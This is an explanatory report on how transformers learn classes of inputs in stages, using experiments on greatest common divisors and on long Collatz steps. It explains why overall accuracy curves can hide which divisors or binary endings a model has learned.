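# Staged learning in transformers: how networks acquire classes of inputs one after another, and what their accuracy curves show

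## What does it mean for a transformer to learn in stages?

In staged learning, a neural network masters one kind of input almost completely while it still fails on the rest, then masters another kind, and so on, so its overall accuracy rises in steps. The best-documented cases are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, trained on two problems about whole numbers. One is finding the greatest common divisor of two integers. The other is computing a distant term of the Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by its half and an odd number by three times itself plus one.

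In this report, an input class is a set of inputs that share a property and that the model learns, or fails to learn, together. A learning curve plots accuracy or loss against training time. A plateau is a flat stretch of the curve, and a step is a rapid rise in accuracy between two plateaus. A stage is a period of training during which the set of classes or skills the model has learned stays the same.

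Neural networks showed step-like learning curves before transformers existed. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, noted that many simulations had shown long plateaus followed by "almost stage-like transitions" to better performance. Researchers later used arithmetic tasks to identify what a network had learned at each step. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, matched the steps to particular divisors, and Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, matched them to particular binary endings of the numbers in the Collatz problem. In later work on language, *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) ties each stage in the loss of GPT-2-style models to a hidden variable in the structure of the sentences.

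### Training on questions and answers

A transformer works on tokens, symbols from a fixed list. To teach it arithmetic, researchers write each problem and its solution as two strings of tokens and train it to translate the first into the second. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for a program that runs such experiments, gives the example of adding 12 and 23. The problem is written as the six tokens +, 1, 2, +, 2, 3 and the solution as +, 3, 5, where each plus sign also marks the start of a number. Integers can also be written in bases other than 10. For example, 160 has the digits 1, 6, 0 in base 10 but 5, 10 in base 30, where each value from 0 to 29 has its own token.

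The models in the divisor and Collatz experiments have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes all the question's tokens together and turns each into a list of numbers (512 in Charton and Narayanan's models) that also depends on the other tokens. The decoder produces the answer one token at a time, using the encoder's lists and the answer tokens it has already produced.

The model's output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start at random values. For each example, the training program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, which measures how far off the output was. These experiments use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. For a single token, the loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it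 is 0.01. The program then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. Each shift is called an update, or a training step in many papers. Charton's divisor models made one update for every 256 examples.

The program regularly measures progress on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. In the arithmetic experiments it does this once per epoch, which here means 300,000 freshly generated training examples, or nearly 1,200 updates at 256 examples each. Elsewhere in machine learning, an epoch is one pass over a fixed dataset. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test inputs for which every token of the answer is right. An answer of 36 to the sum above counts as wrong, although one of its two digits is correct. Loss also reflects partial improvement, because it decreases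 as the model gives the right token more probability, so it can fall for a while even if no more answers become correct. The program can also save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, so that researchers can later examine the model as it was at that point in training.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted sum

Suppose that every test input belongs to exactly one class. Write *f* for the frequency of a class, meaning its share of the test set, and *a* for its class accuracy, the exact-match accuracy on that class alone. Overall accuracy *A* at training time *t* is then

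$$A(t) = \sum_{c} f_c \, a_c(t)$$

with the sum running over all classes *c*. The proof is a matter of counting. In a test set of *N* inputs, class *c* contains *N* × *f* inputs, of which the model answers *N* × *f* × *a* correctly; adding up the correct answers and dividing by *N* gives *A*.

A log in Charton's manual shows the sum at work. After one epoch, a model that reads integers in base 1,000 had to give the greatest common divisor of 10,000 test pairs:

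| Greatest common divisor | Pairs in the test set | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,949 | 5,948 |
| 2 | 1,593 | 1,591 |
| 4 | 375 | 371 |
| 5 | 244 | 244 |
| 8 | 93 | 93 |
| 10 | 63 | 63 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Any other | 1,670 | 0 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 8,323 |

The model reached 83.23 percent accuracy by making only seven mistakes across all examples of the eight divisors it knew and getting every example of the other divisors wrong, rather than by being fairly good at the whole task.

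The identity holds even if the test pairs are sorted into classes at random, but every class would then have roughly the same accuracy and we would learn nothing from the sorting. The identity becomes informative when class accuracies are close to 0 or 1. Charton and Narayanan found that their models for the Collatz problem answered either more than 95 percent of a class correctly or less than 1 percent. In such cases, overall accuracy is almost exactly the combined frequency of the classes learned so far.

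Suppose a task has three classes that make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the inputs, and a model learns them abruptly, in that order, at updates 1,000, 4,000 and 9,000. Each time the model learns a class, its overall accuracy rises by that class's share of the inputs. Accuracy starts at zero, jumps to 50 percent at update 1,000 (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5), to 80 percent at update 4,000 and to 100 percent at update 9,000, and stays flat between jumps.

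A model that improves evenly has the same accuracy on all three classes at every moment, and its curve rises without plateaus. When it reaches 80 percent, it fails on one in five inputs from every class, whereas the staged model at 80 percent fails on every input of the rarest class and on no others. Overall accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. It also doesn't always show which classes a staged model has learned, because a model that had learned only the 30 percent and 20 percent classes would score 50 percent, the same as one that had learned only the 50 percent class.

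Both kinds of learning exist outside made-up examples. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations of training for two very simple networks whose task is to list the properties of an item, for instance that a canary can move and can fly. The mathematics splits the training data into separate distinctions, such as animal against plant or bird against fish, each with a strength *s* that measures how much of the data it accounts for. In a network with a single layer of weights that start near zero, the learned fraction of every distinction at time *t* is

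$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

where τ is a constant that sets the pace of training. The strength *s* does not appear, so all the distinctions are half learned at the same moment. With a second layer of weights, each distinction instead follows an S-shaped curve from a small starting value ε and is learned after a time of about

$$\frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The networks therefore learn a distinction twice as strong in roughly half the time, and they separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish. These networks are far simpler than transformers, and a distinction is not quite an input class, since each item involves several distinctions. But the result shows that the same data can produce even learning in one network and staged learning in another. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the same staging appears "less exactly" in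 nonlinear and attention-based models, which include transformers.

### How many small steps make a smooth curve

When a transformer learns classes of inputs one after another, the steps in its accuracy curve are easy to see if the classes are few and large. If there are instead a hundred classes, each making up 1 percent of the inputs, and the model learns one every 100 updates, each step is only one percentage point high. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, sampling noise alone moves a measured accuracy near 50 percent by about half a point, so the steps barely stand out. If each class also takes 500 updates to go from failure to success, about five classes are improving at any time. When each improves steadily, the steps disappear and total accuracy rises in a straight line, except at the beginning and end. If the classes differ in size and the model learns the common ones first, accuracy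 rises quickly and then ever more slowly, like an ordinary learning curve.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a task of this kind with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to compute whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The network had to learn the positions, which differed between subtasks. The *i*-th most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−1.4</sup>. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

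Michaud and colleagues also wrote down the counterpart of the accuracy identity for loss. Let skill *k* matter for a share *p* of the examples, and let learning it lower the loss on those examples from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has the average loss

$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k$$

If the frequencies fall off as *k*^−(α + 1), for some positive α, the loss that remains to be removed shrinks as *n*^−α. This is a power law, the smooth relation researchers observe between the loss of language models and their size.

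Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how strong the smoothing can be. They trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks of different frequencies, and the weighted average of the task losses took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task.

So a smooth curve can come from sudden learning, but it isn't evidence of it, because gradual learning produces a smooth curve too. In both experiments the researchers had built in the separate tasks themselves, and natural text doesn't divide as neatly. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across language models of increasing size, a few went from badly to well predicted at one size, but most improved at several sizes. Stage-like behaviour can also come from gradual change. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro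 and McClelland simulated children judging which side of a balance scale will go down. Their network went from considering only the weights to considering distance as well, a change that other psychologists had described as a switch between discrete rules. It reproduced nearly all of the children's data through small, continuous adjustments, although a few children made larger jumps than the model typically did.

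### The difference from grokking

Accuracy also jumps after a long wait in grokking, where a model abruptly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term. In its best-known example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, training on a fixed half of the 9,312 possible equations and being tested on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 updates, but test accuracy barely improved before update 100,000 and took close to a million updates to catch up. For most of that time the model had memorised its training examples but could not solve the other equations. The delay was shorter when the training set was larger.

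The divisor and Collatz models have no such set to memorise, because the program generates new examples throughout training. Charton drew pairs from a pool of a trillion, so even a run of 1,000 epochs, or 300 million examples, uses at most 0.03 percent of the pool. Training examples are as new to the model as test examples, so there is no overfitting to recover from. The training loss therefore distinguishes the two phenomena. It is already close to zero during the wait in grokking, but stays higher on a plateau in staged learning because the model still fails on whole classes of its training examples.

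The field's terminology blurs this difference. Charton writes that models "grokked" small primes that they learned only after a long plateau, and calls the phenomenon related to grokking. The resemblance is in the shape of the test curve.

Arithmetic can also produce true grokking if the training set is fixed and small. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single step of the Collatz sequence. In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 updates. When the set contained enough different integers, accuracy on new integers passed 90 percent at about the same time. With fewer integers, accuracy rose slowly over tens of thousands of updates or did not reach 90 percent within the 30,000 allowed. The boundary between these outcomes lay between 4,000 and 8,000 integers in base 8 and near 500 in base 6.

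### Looking inside a checkpoint

Accuracy and loss measure only a model's outputs. Researchers also study its activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a given fact from these activations, such as the input's remainder when divided by 8. In an ablation, they remove or mask part of the model or its input to see what depends on that part.

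A probe's accuracy on a trained model needs to be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could read such remainders as accurately from an encoder with random weights as from a trained one. In base 8, the remainder on division by 8 is the last digit of the input, so a probe can recover it before the model has learned anything.

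## In what order does a transformer learn greatest common divisors?

A transformer trained on greatest common divisors (GCDs) first learns those it can recognise from the last digits of the two numbers. In base 10, these are products of 2s and 5s. It learns higher powers of these primes one at a time, and each produces a step in the learning curve. In large bases, it sometimes also learns small primes that do not divide the base, such as 3 in base 1,000, after hundreds of epochs.

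Small transformers could almost always tell which of two fractions was larger, but they almost never managed to add two fractions or reduce one to lowest terms. Adding and reducing fractions both require a greatest common divisor (GCD), so Charton trained models to compute just the GCD.

### The experiment

The main models had four layers. Each training example used two whole numbers chosen at random between 1 and 1 million. Charton trained separate models in 20 number bases from 2 to 1,024, and later used bases up to 10,000.

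After each epoch, the program tested the model on two sets of 100,000 new pairs. The natural test set has the same mix of pairs as the training data. About 61 percent have a GCD of 1, and only about 6 in 100,000 have a GCD of 100. The balanced test set has about 1,000 pairs for every GCD from 1 to 100. To make such a pair, the program picks a number *k* from 1 to 100, draws two numbers with no common factor above 1, each at most one million divided by *k*, and multiplies both by *k*. Charton used the balanced set to count how many of the first 100 GCDs a model got right.

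In this task, all pairs with the same GCD form one input class.

### Three rules that predict the answers

Charton found that three rules describe what the models answer, including when they are wrong:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer. This holds for about 99.9 percent of pairs.
2. The correct answers are products of primes that divide the base.
3. Every other pair gets the largest correctly learned divisor that divides its true GCD.

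A model in base 10 learned 13 of the first 100 GCDs: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. When the true GCD is 15, it answers 5, because 5 is the largest number on this list that divides 15. When the true GCD is 14, it answers 2, and when it is 7, it answers 1. The same GCD can get a different answer in another base:

| True GCD | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 30 |
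|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 48 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Charton concluded from the first rule that a model can tell whether two pairs have the same GCD, but a model could follow the rule without this ability. A number divides both members of a pair exactly when it divides their GCD, so any model that only checks a fixed list of divisors will treat all pairs with the same GCD alike. The base 10 model answers 1 for GCDs of 1, 3 and 7, and those answers don't indicate that it can tell the three classes apart.

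### How the last digits reveal a divisor

The last two digits of a number are enough to test whether 4 divides it. For example, 7,316 is 73 × 100 + 16, and since 4 divides 100, it divides 7,316 exactly when it divides 16. In general, if *f* divides the *n*-th power of the base, the last *n* digits are enough to test whether *f* divides a number. In base 10, one digit is enough for 2 and 5, two for 4 and 25, three for 8, and four for 16. No number of final digits is enough for 3 or 7, because multiples of these primes can have any ending.

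In a prime base, the test amounts to counting the zeros at the end of each number. In base 2, 8 is written as 1000 and 12 as 1100. They end in three and two zeros, and the smaller count gives the correct GCD, 2² = 4. But 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110 in base 2. Since 111 has no zeros at the end, the same method gives 1, although the GCD is 7.

Charton writes that in practice the models learn only the divisibility tests that need no more than two digits. This fits the results for larger bases, where the base 210 model learned 4 but not 8, and the base 420 model learned 16 but not 32. But models with smaller bases learned tests that need more digits. The base 10 model learned 16, which takes four digits, and the base 2 model learned 64, which takes six.

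### The steps in base 30

Base 30 has three prime factors, 2, 3 and 5, and its learning curve on the balanced test set has three clear steps after a quick start:

| Epoch | New prime powers | Newly correct GCDs | Total correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few | 2, 4, 3, 9, 5 | 1 and all products of these | 17 |
| About 50 | 25 | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 21 |
| About 220 | 8 | 8, 24, 40, 72 | 25 |
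| About 660 | 27 | 27, 54 | 27 |

Each step comes from learning a single prime power. Once the model can recognise 8, it also gets 24, 40 and 72 right, because it already knows the other factors, 3, 5 and 9. Before this step, the third rule gives 12, 20 and 36 for those three GCDs. The model still gets 56 wrong after the step, because 56 is 8 × 7 and it never learns 7.

The plateaus grow longer as training goes on. Charton attributes this to the rarity of large divisors in the training data, and adding a few more pairs with large GCDs did shorten the plateaus. But rarity doesn't fully explain the order in which the model learns divisors. Both numbers are multiples of 8 in one random pair out of 64, and multiples of 25 in one out of 625. The model therefore saw about ten times as many pairs of multiples of 8, yet it learned 8 about 170 epochs later than 25.

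The number of digits may explain the difference. In base 30, a multiple of 25 has one of 36 possible two-digit endings, while a multiple of 8 has one of 3,375 possible three-digit endings. In base 210, the last two digits are enough to identify multiples of 9, 25 and 49, so the number of digits can't explain the order in which the model learns them. Charton (2023) reports in *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?*, the first version of the paper, that the model learned 9 at epoch 30, 25 at epoch 400 and 49 at epoch 500, from the most common to the rarest.

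### Learning as a sieve

Charton compares this process to the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of finding primes by crossing out the multiples of each prime in turn. At any point in training, a model sorts all pairs into groups that get the same answer. A base 2 model that has learned the powers of two up to 32 has six groups, with the answers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The group with the answer 4 contains the pairs whose GCD is 4, 12, 20, 28 and so on. If the model then learns to recognise multiples of 3, this group splits. Pairs with a GCD of 12 now get the answer 12, while those with a GCD of 4, 20 or 28 still get 4. The other five groups split in the same way, which adds the answers 3, 6, 24, 48 and 96.

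This explains why a model never needs a separate step to learn a number like 6, because it can already recognise 6 once it can recognise 2 and 3. It does need a separate step for a power such as 9, because a number divisible by 3 may not be divisible by 9.

The earlier log from Charton's manual contains a small confirmation. The base 1,000 model correctly predicted GCDs of 40 but not 25, although a GCD of 25 is about two and a half times as common. A GCD of 40 requires only 8 and 5, which the model had already learned, while 25 is a new prime power.

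In the sieve, the model answers with the smallest member of each group, probably because that member is the most common. In base 10, the group with the answer 1 contains 72 percent of all pairs, and 84 percent of those have a GCD of 1. A model that can't tell the members of a group apart is right most often if it always gives the most common one. In Charton's experiments with equally common divisors, the answer for each group changed from one epoch to the next, which supports this explanation.

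Charton writes that transformers "learn a sieve algorithm". His evidence, which comes from inputs and answers, is strong for the order in which a model acquires divisors. It is much weaker for what a trained model does with a given pair, because a network could check all its divisors at once, rather than sieving in sequence, and give the same answers.

The answers rule out Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for computing a GCD. That algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 700,007 and 700,000, the first remainder is 7, and 7 divides 700,000 exactly, so the GCD is 7 after two divisions. Under the three rules, a base 10 model answers 1. Euclid's algorithm doesn't use prime factors and works equally well in every base, so a model that had learned it should not succeed on a GCD of 25 and fail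 on a GCD of 7.

Other kinds of network end up learning similar sets of divisors. Charton trained LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs that process tokens one at a time and carry a memory forward. After 500 epochs they got 15 GCDs right in base 10, 30 to 32 in base 30, and 2 in base 31, compared with 13, 27 and 2 for transformers. Because these are final counts, they are better evidence that the networks can learn the same divisors than that they learn them in the same order.

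### Small primes that arrive late

After 84 epochs, one model trained in base 1,000, whose only prime factors are 2 and 5, had learned the same 13 GCDs as the base 10 model. Its loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs, and training seemed to be over. But its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2 percent at epoch 188 to 93 percent at epoch 193. By epoch 220 the model had also learned the GCDs that are 3 times one it already knew, such as 6, 15 and 48, which brought its total to 22.

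During those five epochs the model trained on only about 100,000 pairs with a GCD of 3. It had trained on nearly four million of them before epoch 188, with almost no effect on its answers.

Unlike the earlier tests, the test for 3 uses the sum of the digits. In base 1,000, as in base 10, a number is divisible by 3 exactly when that sum is. Almost every number in the data has at most two digits in base 1,000, but each digit can take 1,000 values. A model that used this test would have to learn the remainder of each value on division by 3 and then combine the remainders of both digits. Charton did not establish whether the models do this.

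With the ordinary mix of training pairs, primes that do not divide the base appeared only in large bases, and only after long training. The epochs in this table are the first at which accuracy on the given GCD reached 90 percent:

| Base | Prime factors of the base | Later GCDs (epoch learned) |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 5 | 2 (634) |
| 2,017 | 2,017 | 2 (142), 3 (392) |
| 2,023 | 7, 17 | 3 (101), 2 (205), 4 (599) |
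| 2,187 | 3 | 2 (86), 4 (315), 5 (650) |
| 2,401, one run | 7 | 2 (39), 3 (346) |
| 2,401, another run | 7 | 3 (117), 2 (399), 4 (642) |
| 4,000 | 2, 5 | 3 (599) |
| 4,913 | 17 | 2 (54), 3 (138), 4 (648), 5 (873) |

Models tend to learn smaller divisors first because they are more common, but not always. The base 2,023 model learned 3 before 2, and in base 2,401 one run learned 2 first while another learned 3 first. The timing depends heavily on the random starting weights. In base 2,023, Charton found that models learned the same GCDs in the same order but needed anywhere from 200 to 600 epochs.

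Later work found similar late jumps in accuracy on a related task. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a transformer to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after dividing by a third, the modulus, which ranged from 1 to 100. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy rose from 20 to 100 percent for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 together, which are all the multiples of 23 in the range. This fits the idea that models learn factors and combine them, because the remainder on division by 46 follows from the remainders on division by 2 and by 23. But Africa and colleagues found no clear grouping of these multiples after the jump in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each number token.

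Networks also learn divisors gradually on tasks where the output isn't a divisor. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) notes that a standard network trained to recognise squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1, slowly learns to detect divisibility by 4, 9, 25 and so on.

### 81 percent accuracy with seven correct divisors

The base 2 model scored 81.6 percent on the natural test set, but on the balanced set it got only 7 of the first 100 GCDs right: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The gap arises because GCDs occur at different frequencies in the two sets.

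Two large random numbers are both multiples of *k* with probability 1/*k*². Their GCD is exactly *k* if, after division by *k*, they have no common factor left. The probability of that is a constant *c*, whatever the value of *k*, so a GCD of *k* has probability *c*/*k*². These probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so *c* is 6/π²:

$$P(\gcd = k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

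For the seven GCDs that the base 2 model knows, this gives:

| GCD | Share of natural test pairs (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.79 |
| 2 | 15.20 |
| 4 | 3.80 |
| 8 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.01 |
| Total | 81.05 |

The reported figure is half a point above the total. Charton attributes such small excesses to sampling error in the test set. The reported scores are also the best of six runs, which biases them upward. In base 997, a model that predicts 1 for every GCD up to 100 still scores 61 percent.

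The same sum works for bases with several prime factors. If a model has learned every power of each prime *p* that divides its base, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2} \prod_{p \mid B} \frac{p^2}{p^2 - 1}$$

where *B* is the base and each factor is the sum of the series 1 + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*⁴ + …. This gives 84.4 percent for base 10 and 71.2 percent for base 15, close to the measured 84.7 and 71.7 percent. Charton's appendix uses a different formula for such bases, which gives 88.6 and 80.3 percent, and it explains the apparent shortfall by prime powers that the models have not learned. The formula is mistaken, and adding up the frequencies directly leaves no shortfall to explain.

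In base 30, the natural frequencies of the GCDs give accuracies of about 93.2, 93.4, 94.5 and 94.6 percent for the four stages. Learning 25 and its multiples adds four correct GCDs on the balanced set but less than 0.2 points of accuracy on the natural one. Learning 27 and 54, the last step, adds about 0.1 points, barely more than the sampling noise in a test of 100,000 pairs. Natural accuracy reached 93 percent after six epochs, so anyone who watched only that measure would think the model was almost finished and would miss most of the steps.

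These levels also help interpret Charton's tests of model size. In base 30, accuracy did not rise steadily with size across models ranging from under 300,000 to 714 million weights. All the scores were either between 93.3 and 93.8 percent or between 94.6 and 94.7 percent. These two clusters are close to the expected accuracies before and after a model learns 8, so the small differences between models probably reflect whether they had learned 8.

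A prime learned late can have a much larger effect. In base 1,000, learning 3 and its multiples raises the expected natural accuracy from about 84 to 94 percent, because many pairs have a GCD of 3, 6 or 12.

*Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) calls accuracy on random pairs "overly optimistic" and instead counts how many GCDs out of 100 a model predicts correctly. Models using base 1,000 averaged 27 after about a billion fresh examples, but repeating a set of 25 million examples raised the average to 62.

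The natural score is therefore a poor guide to how many GCDs a model has learned, and its plateaus depend on which primes divide the base. Charton and Narayanan point out that the Collatz problem differs because models in all bases pass through the same accuracy levels. It is also harder in that the model has to calculate a different answer for each input in a class, whereas every pair in a GCD class has the same answer.

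## Which inputs does a transformer learn first in the Collatz problem?

In the Collatz problem, transformers first learn the odd numbers that end in 001 in binary, which make up a quarter of their inputs. They then learn the numbers that end in 1011, and after that those that end in 1101 or 00111. Charton and Narayanan found the same order in every base they tried, including those where a number's last digits give no information about its binary ending. Each ending corresponds to a particular series of calculations, and its frequency determines the height of its step in the accuracy curve.

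### The long Collatz step

The Collatz rule halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying the rule to any positive integer eventually produces 1. The transformers received an odd number and had to output a particular odd number that comes later in its sequence, a task that doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true.

If *n* is odd, 3*n* + 1 is even, so a halving always follows. Combining the two operations gives a single up-step, which takes *n* to (3*n* + 1)/2. A long Collatz step begins at an odd number, repeats the up-step *k* times until the result is even, and then halves *k*′ times until the result is odd again. The numbers *k* and *k*′ are called loop lengths because a computer program would carry out each part as a loop. Charton and Narayanan write κ(*n*) for the odd number at the end.

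*Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, a set of lecture slides by Charton, uses 27 as an example. The first up-step gives (3 × 27 + 1)/2 = 41, and the second gives (3 × 41 + 1)/2 = 62. Since 62 is even, the up-steps stop and *k* is 2. One halving gives 31, which is odd, so *k*′ is 1 and κ(27) = 31. For 37, one up-step gives 56, and three halvings give 28, 14 and 7, so *k* is 1, *k*′ is 3 and κ(37) = 7.

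There is also a formula for the result. An up-step multiplies *n* + 1 by 3/2, because (3*n* + 1)/2 + 1 equals 3(*n* + 1)/2. After *k* up-steps, the current number plus 1 is therefore (3/2)^*k* times *n* + 1. Subtracting the 1 and halving *k*′ times gives

$$\kappa(n) = \frac{\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{k}(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}$$

For 27, the result is (28 × 9/4 − 1)/2 = (63 − 1)/2 = 31. For 37, it is (38 × 3/2 − 1)/8 = (57 − 1)/8 = 7.

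The loop lengths *k* and *k*′ depend on *n*, so a model has to find the right version of the formula for each input as well as do the arithmetic. The task would be simple if *k* and *k*′ were the same for every *n*. With both equal to 1, for instance, the formula reduces to κ(*n*) = (3*n* + 1)/4.

### The experiment in 56 bases

Charton and Narayanan trained a separate model for each base from 2 to 57, using about 300 million examples per model. The inputs were random odd numbers up to 10¹². The models had four encoder layers and one decoder layer, according to Charton's slides *Mathematical Discovery*. At every epoch, the researchers tested each model on a new set of 100,000 random inputs.

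Memorisation can't explain the results, since 300 million examples cover only 0.06 percent of the 500 billion possible inputs. Choosing from a short list of answers can't explain them either, since Charton counts about 253 billion different correct answers.

Final accuracy ranged from 25 percent in base 3 to 99.7 percent in bases 16, 24 and 32. Most even bases ended above 90 percent, while no odd base reached 90. Input length doesn't explain the difference. A number near a trillion has 40 digits in base 2 and 7 in base 57, yet the base 2 model scored about 98 percent and the base 57 model less than 66.

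Most of the models for odd bases ended in one of three narrow accuracy ranges. Of the 28, eight ended between 55 and 57 percent, eleven between 70 and 72, and four between 81 and 83. Some models learned faster than others and some stopped early, but their learning curves all followed the same series of plateaus, at about 25, 37, 56, 71 and 82 percent.

Charton and Narayanan compared the models in bases 15 and 17, which both scored about 82 percent, to see whether they failed on the same inputs. The models were either both right or both wrong on 98 percent of the test inputs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 70 percent of inputs (0.82² + 0.18²). A number has quite different digits in the two bases, so an input's difficulty must depend mostly on the number itself.

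The difficulty also seems specific to the long step. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained models on a single application of the Collatz rule, and with enough data they reached full accuracy in all six bases. The comparison is limited because all six bases were even, and the long-step models also did well in them.

### How the classes came to light

To find the classes, Charton and Narayanan grouped the test inputs by their remainder when divided by 2^*p*. Two numbers have the same remainder exactly when their last *p* binary digits, or bits, are the same. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each remainder and increased *p* until accuracy in every group was either above 95 percent or below 1 percent.

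Suppose, for example, that a model has learned exactly the numbers that end in 001 and 1011. Its overall accuracy is 37.5 percent, and the test would proceed like this:

| Divisor | Binary ending and accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1: 37.5 |
| 4 | 01: 50; 11: 25 |
| 8 | 001: 100; 101: 0; 011: 50; 111: 0 |
| 16 | 0011: 0; 1011: 100 |

With a divisor of 4, the model appears to be moderately good at one group and poor at the other. With a divisor of 8, the model gets either every number right or every number wrong in three of the four groups. Only the group of numbers ending in 011 in binary is mixed, and a divisor of 16 separates the numbers the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

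The test would be worthless if *p* could grow without limit, because each group would eventually contain a single test input and its accuracy would have to be 0 or 100 percent. But the first four classes need at most five bits. There are 16 odd endings of five bits, so each of these groups contains about 6,250 of the 100,000 test inputs. The accuracy of a group that large would almost never be above 95 percent or below 1 percent by chance.

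The first endings that the models learn each correspond to one pair of loop lengths:

| Binary ending | *k* | *k*′ | κ(*n*) for this ending | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | (3*n* + 1)/4 | 9 → 14 → 7 |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | (9*n* + 5)/8 | 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | (3*n* + 1)/8 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | (27*n* + 19)/16 | 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 |

The number 27 is 11011 in binary, so it belongs to the second class. The number 37 is 100101 and belongs to none of the four. A model that has learned only these classes should therefore get 27 right and 37 wrong.

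When a model answers more than 95 percent of a class correctly, it must be applying the formula for that class almost perfectly to numbers up to a trillion. Charton concludes that arithmetic isn't the models' main difficulty. They fail on inputs whose loop lengths they have not learned to handle, and their wrong answers follow regular patterns.

In an even base, part of the binary ending is easy to read. In base 32, for example, the last digit of a number determines its last five bits. This helps explain why models in even bases learn more classes. In base 3, the last digits don't determine any of the binary ending. Numbers that end in 000, for example, are multiples of 27, which can have any binary ending. A model has to combine all the digits to find even the last two bits. But the odd-base models still learned the inputs in groups with the same binary ending.

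### Why the ending determines the loop lengths

The number of up-steps equals the number of 1s at the end of the input in binary. Adding 1 to the input turns those 1s into 0s. For example, 27 is 11011 and 28 is 11100. So if *n* ends in exactly *k* ones, *n* + 1 is divisible by 2 exactly *k* times. Each up-step multiplies *n* + 1 by 3/2, which removes one factor of 2. As long as a factor of 2 remains, the current number is odd and another up-step follows. After *k* up-steps no factor of 2 remains, so the number is even and the halvings begin.

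It is less obvious that the ending also determines the number of halvings. Charton shows this first for *k* = 1, where the input ends in 01 and has the form 4*m* + 1:

1. The up-step gives (12*m* + 4)/2 = 6*m* + 2, and the first halving gives 3*m* + 1.
2. If *m* is even, 3*m* + 1 is odd and the long step is over, so *k*′ = 1. The input ends in 001.
3. If *m* is odd, write it as 2*q* + 1. The number 3*m* + 1 is then 6*q* + 4, and a second halving gives 3*q* + 2. If *q* is odd, this is odd too, so *k*′ = 2. The input is 8*q* + 5 and ends in 1101.
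4. If *q* is even, write it as 2*r*. A third halving gives 3*r* + 1, and the input is 16*r* + 5, which ends in 0101. Since 3*r* + 1 has the same form as 3*m* + 1, the argument starts again at step 2 with *r* in place of *m*.

For instance, if *r* is even, then *k*′ = 3 and the input ends in 00101, as with 37 = 16 × 2 + 5.

The value of *k*′ is one less than the number of bits in the input that match the alternating sequence …010101, counting from the right and stopping before the first mismatch. For example, 37 is 100101 in binary. Its last four bits, 0101, match the sequence, but the next bit is 0 where the sequence has 1, so *k*′ is 4 − 1 = 3.

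Charton and Narayanan proved that a similar rule holds for every *k*. There is one special binary sequence for each *k*, which ends in *k* ones and continues to the left with a repeating block. If *s* is the number of final bits that the input shares with this sequence, then

$$k' = s - k$$

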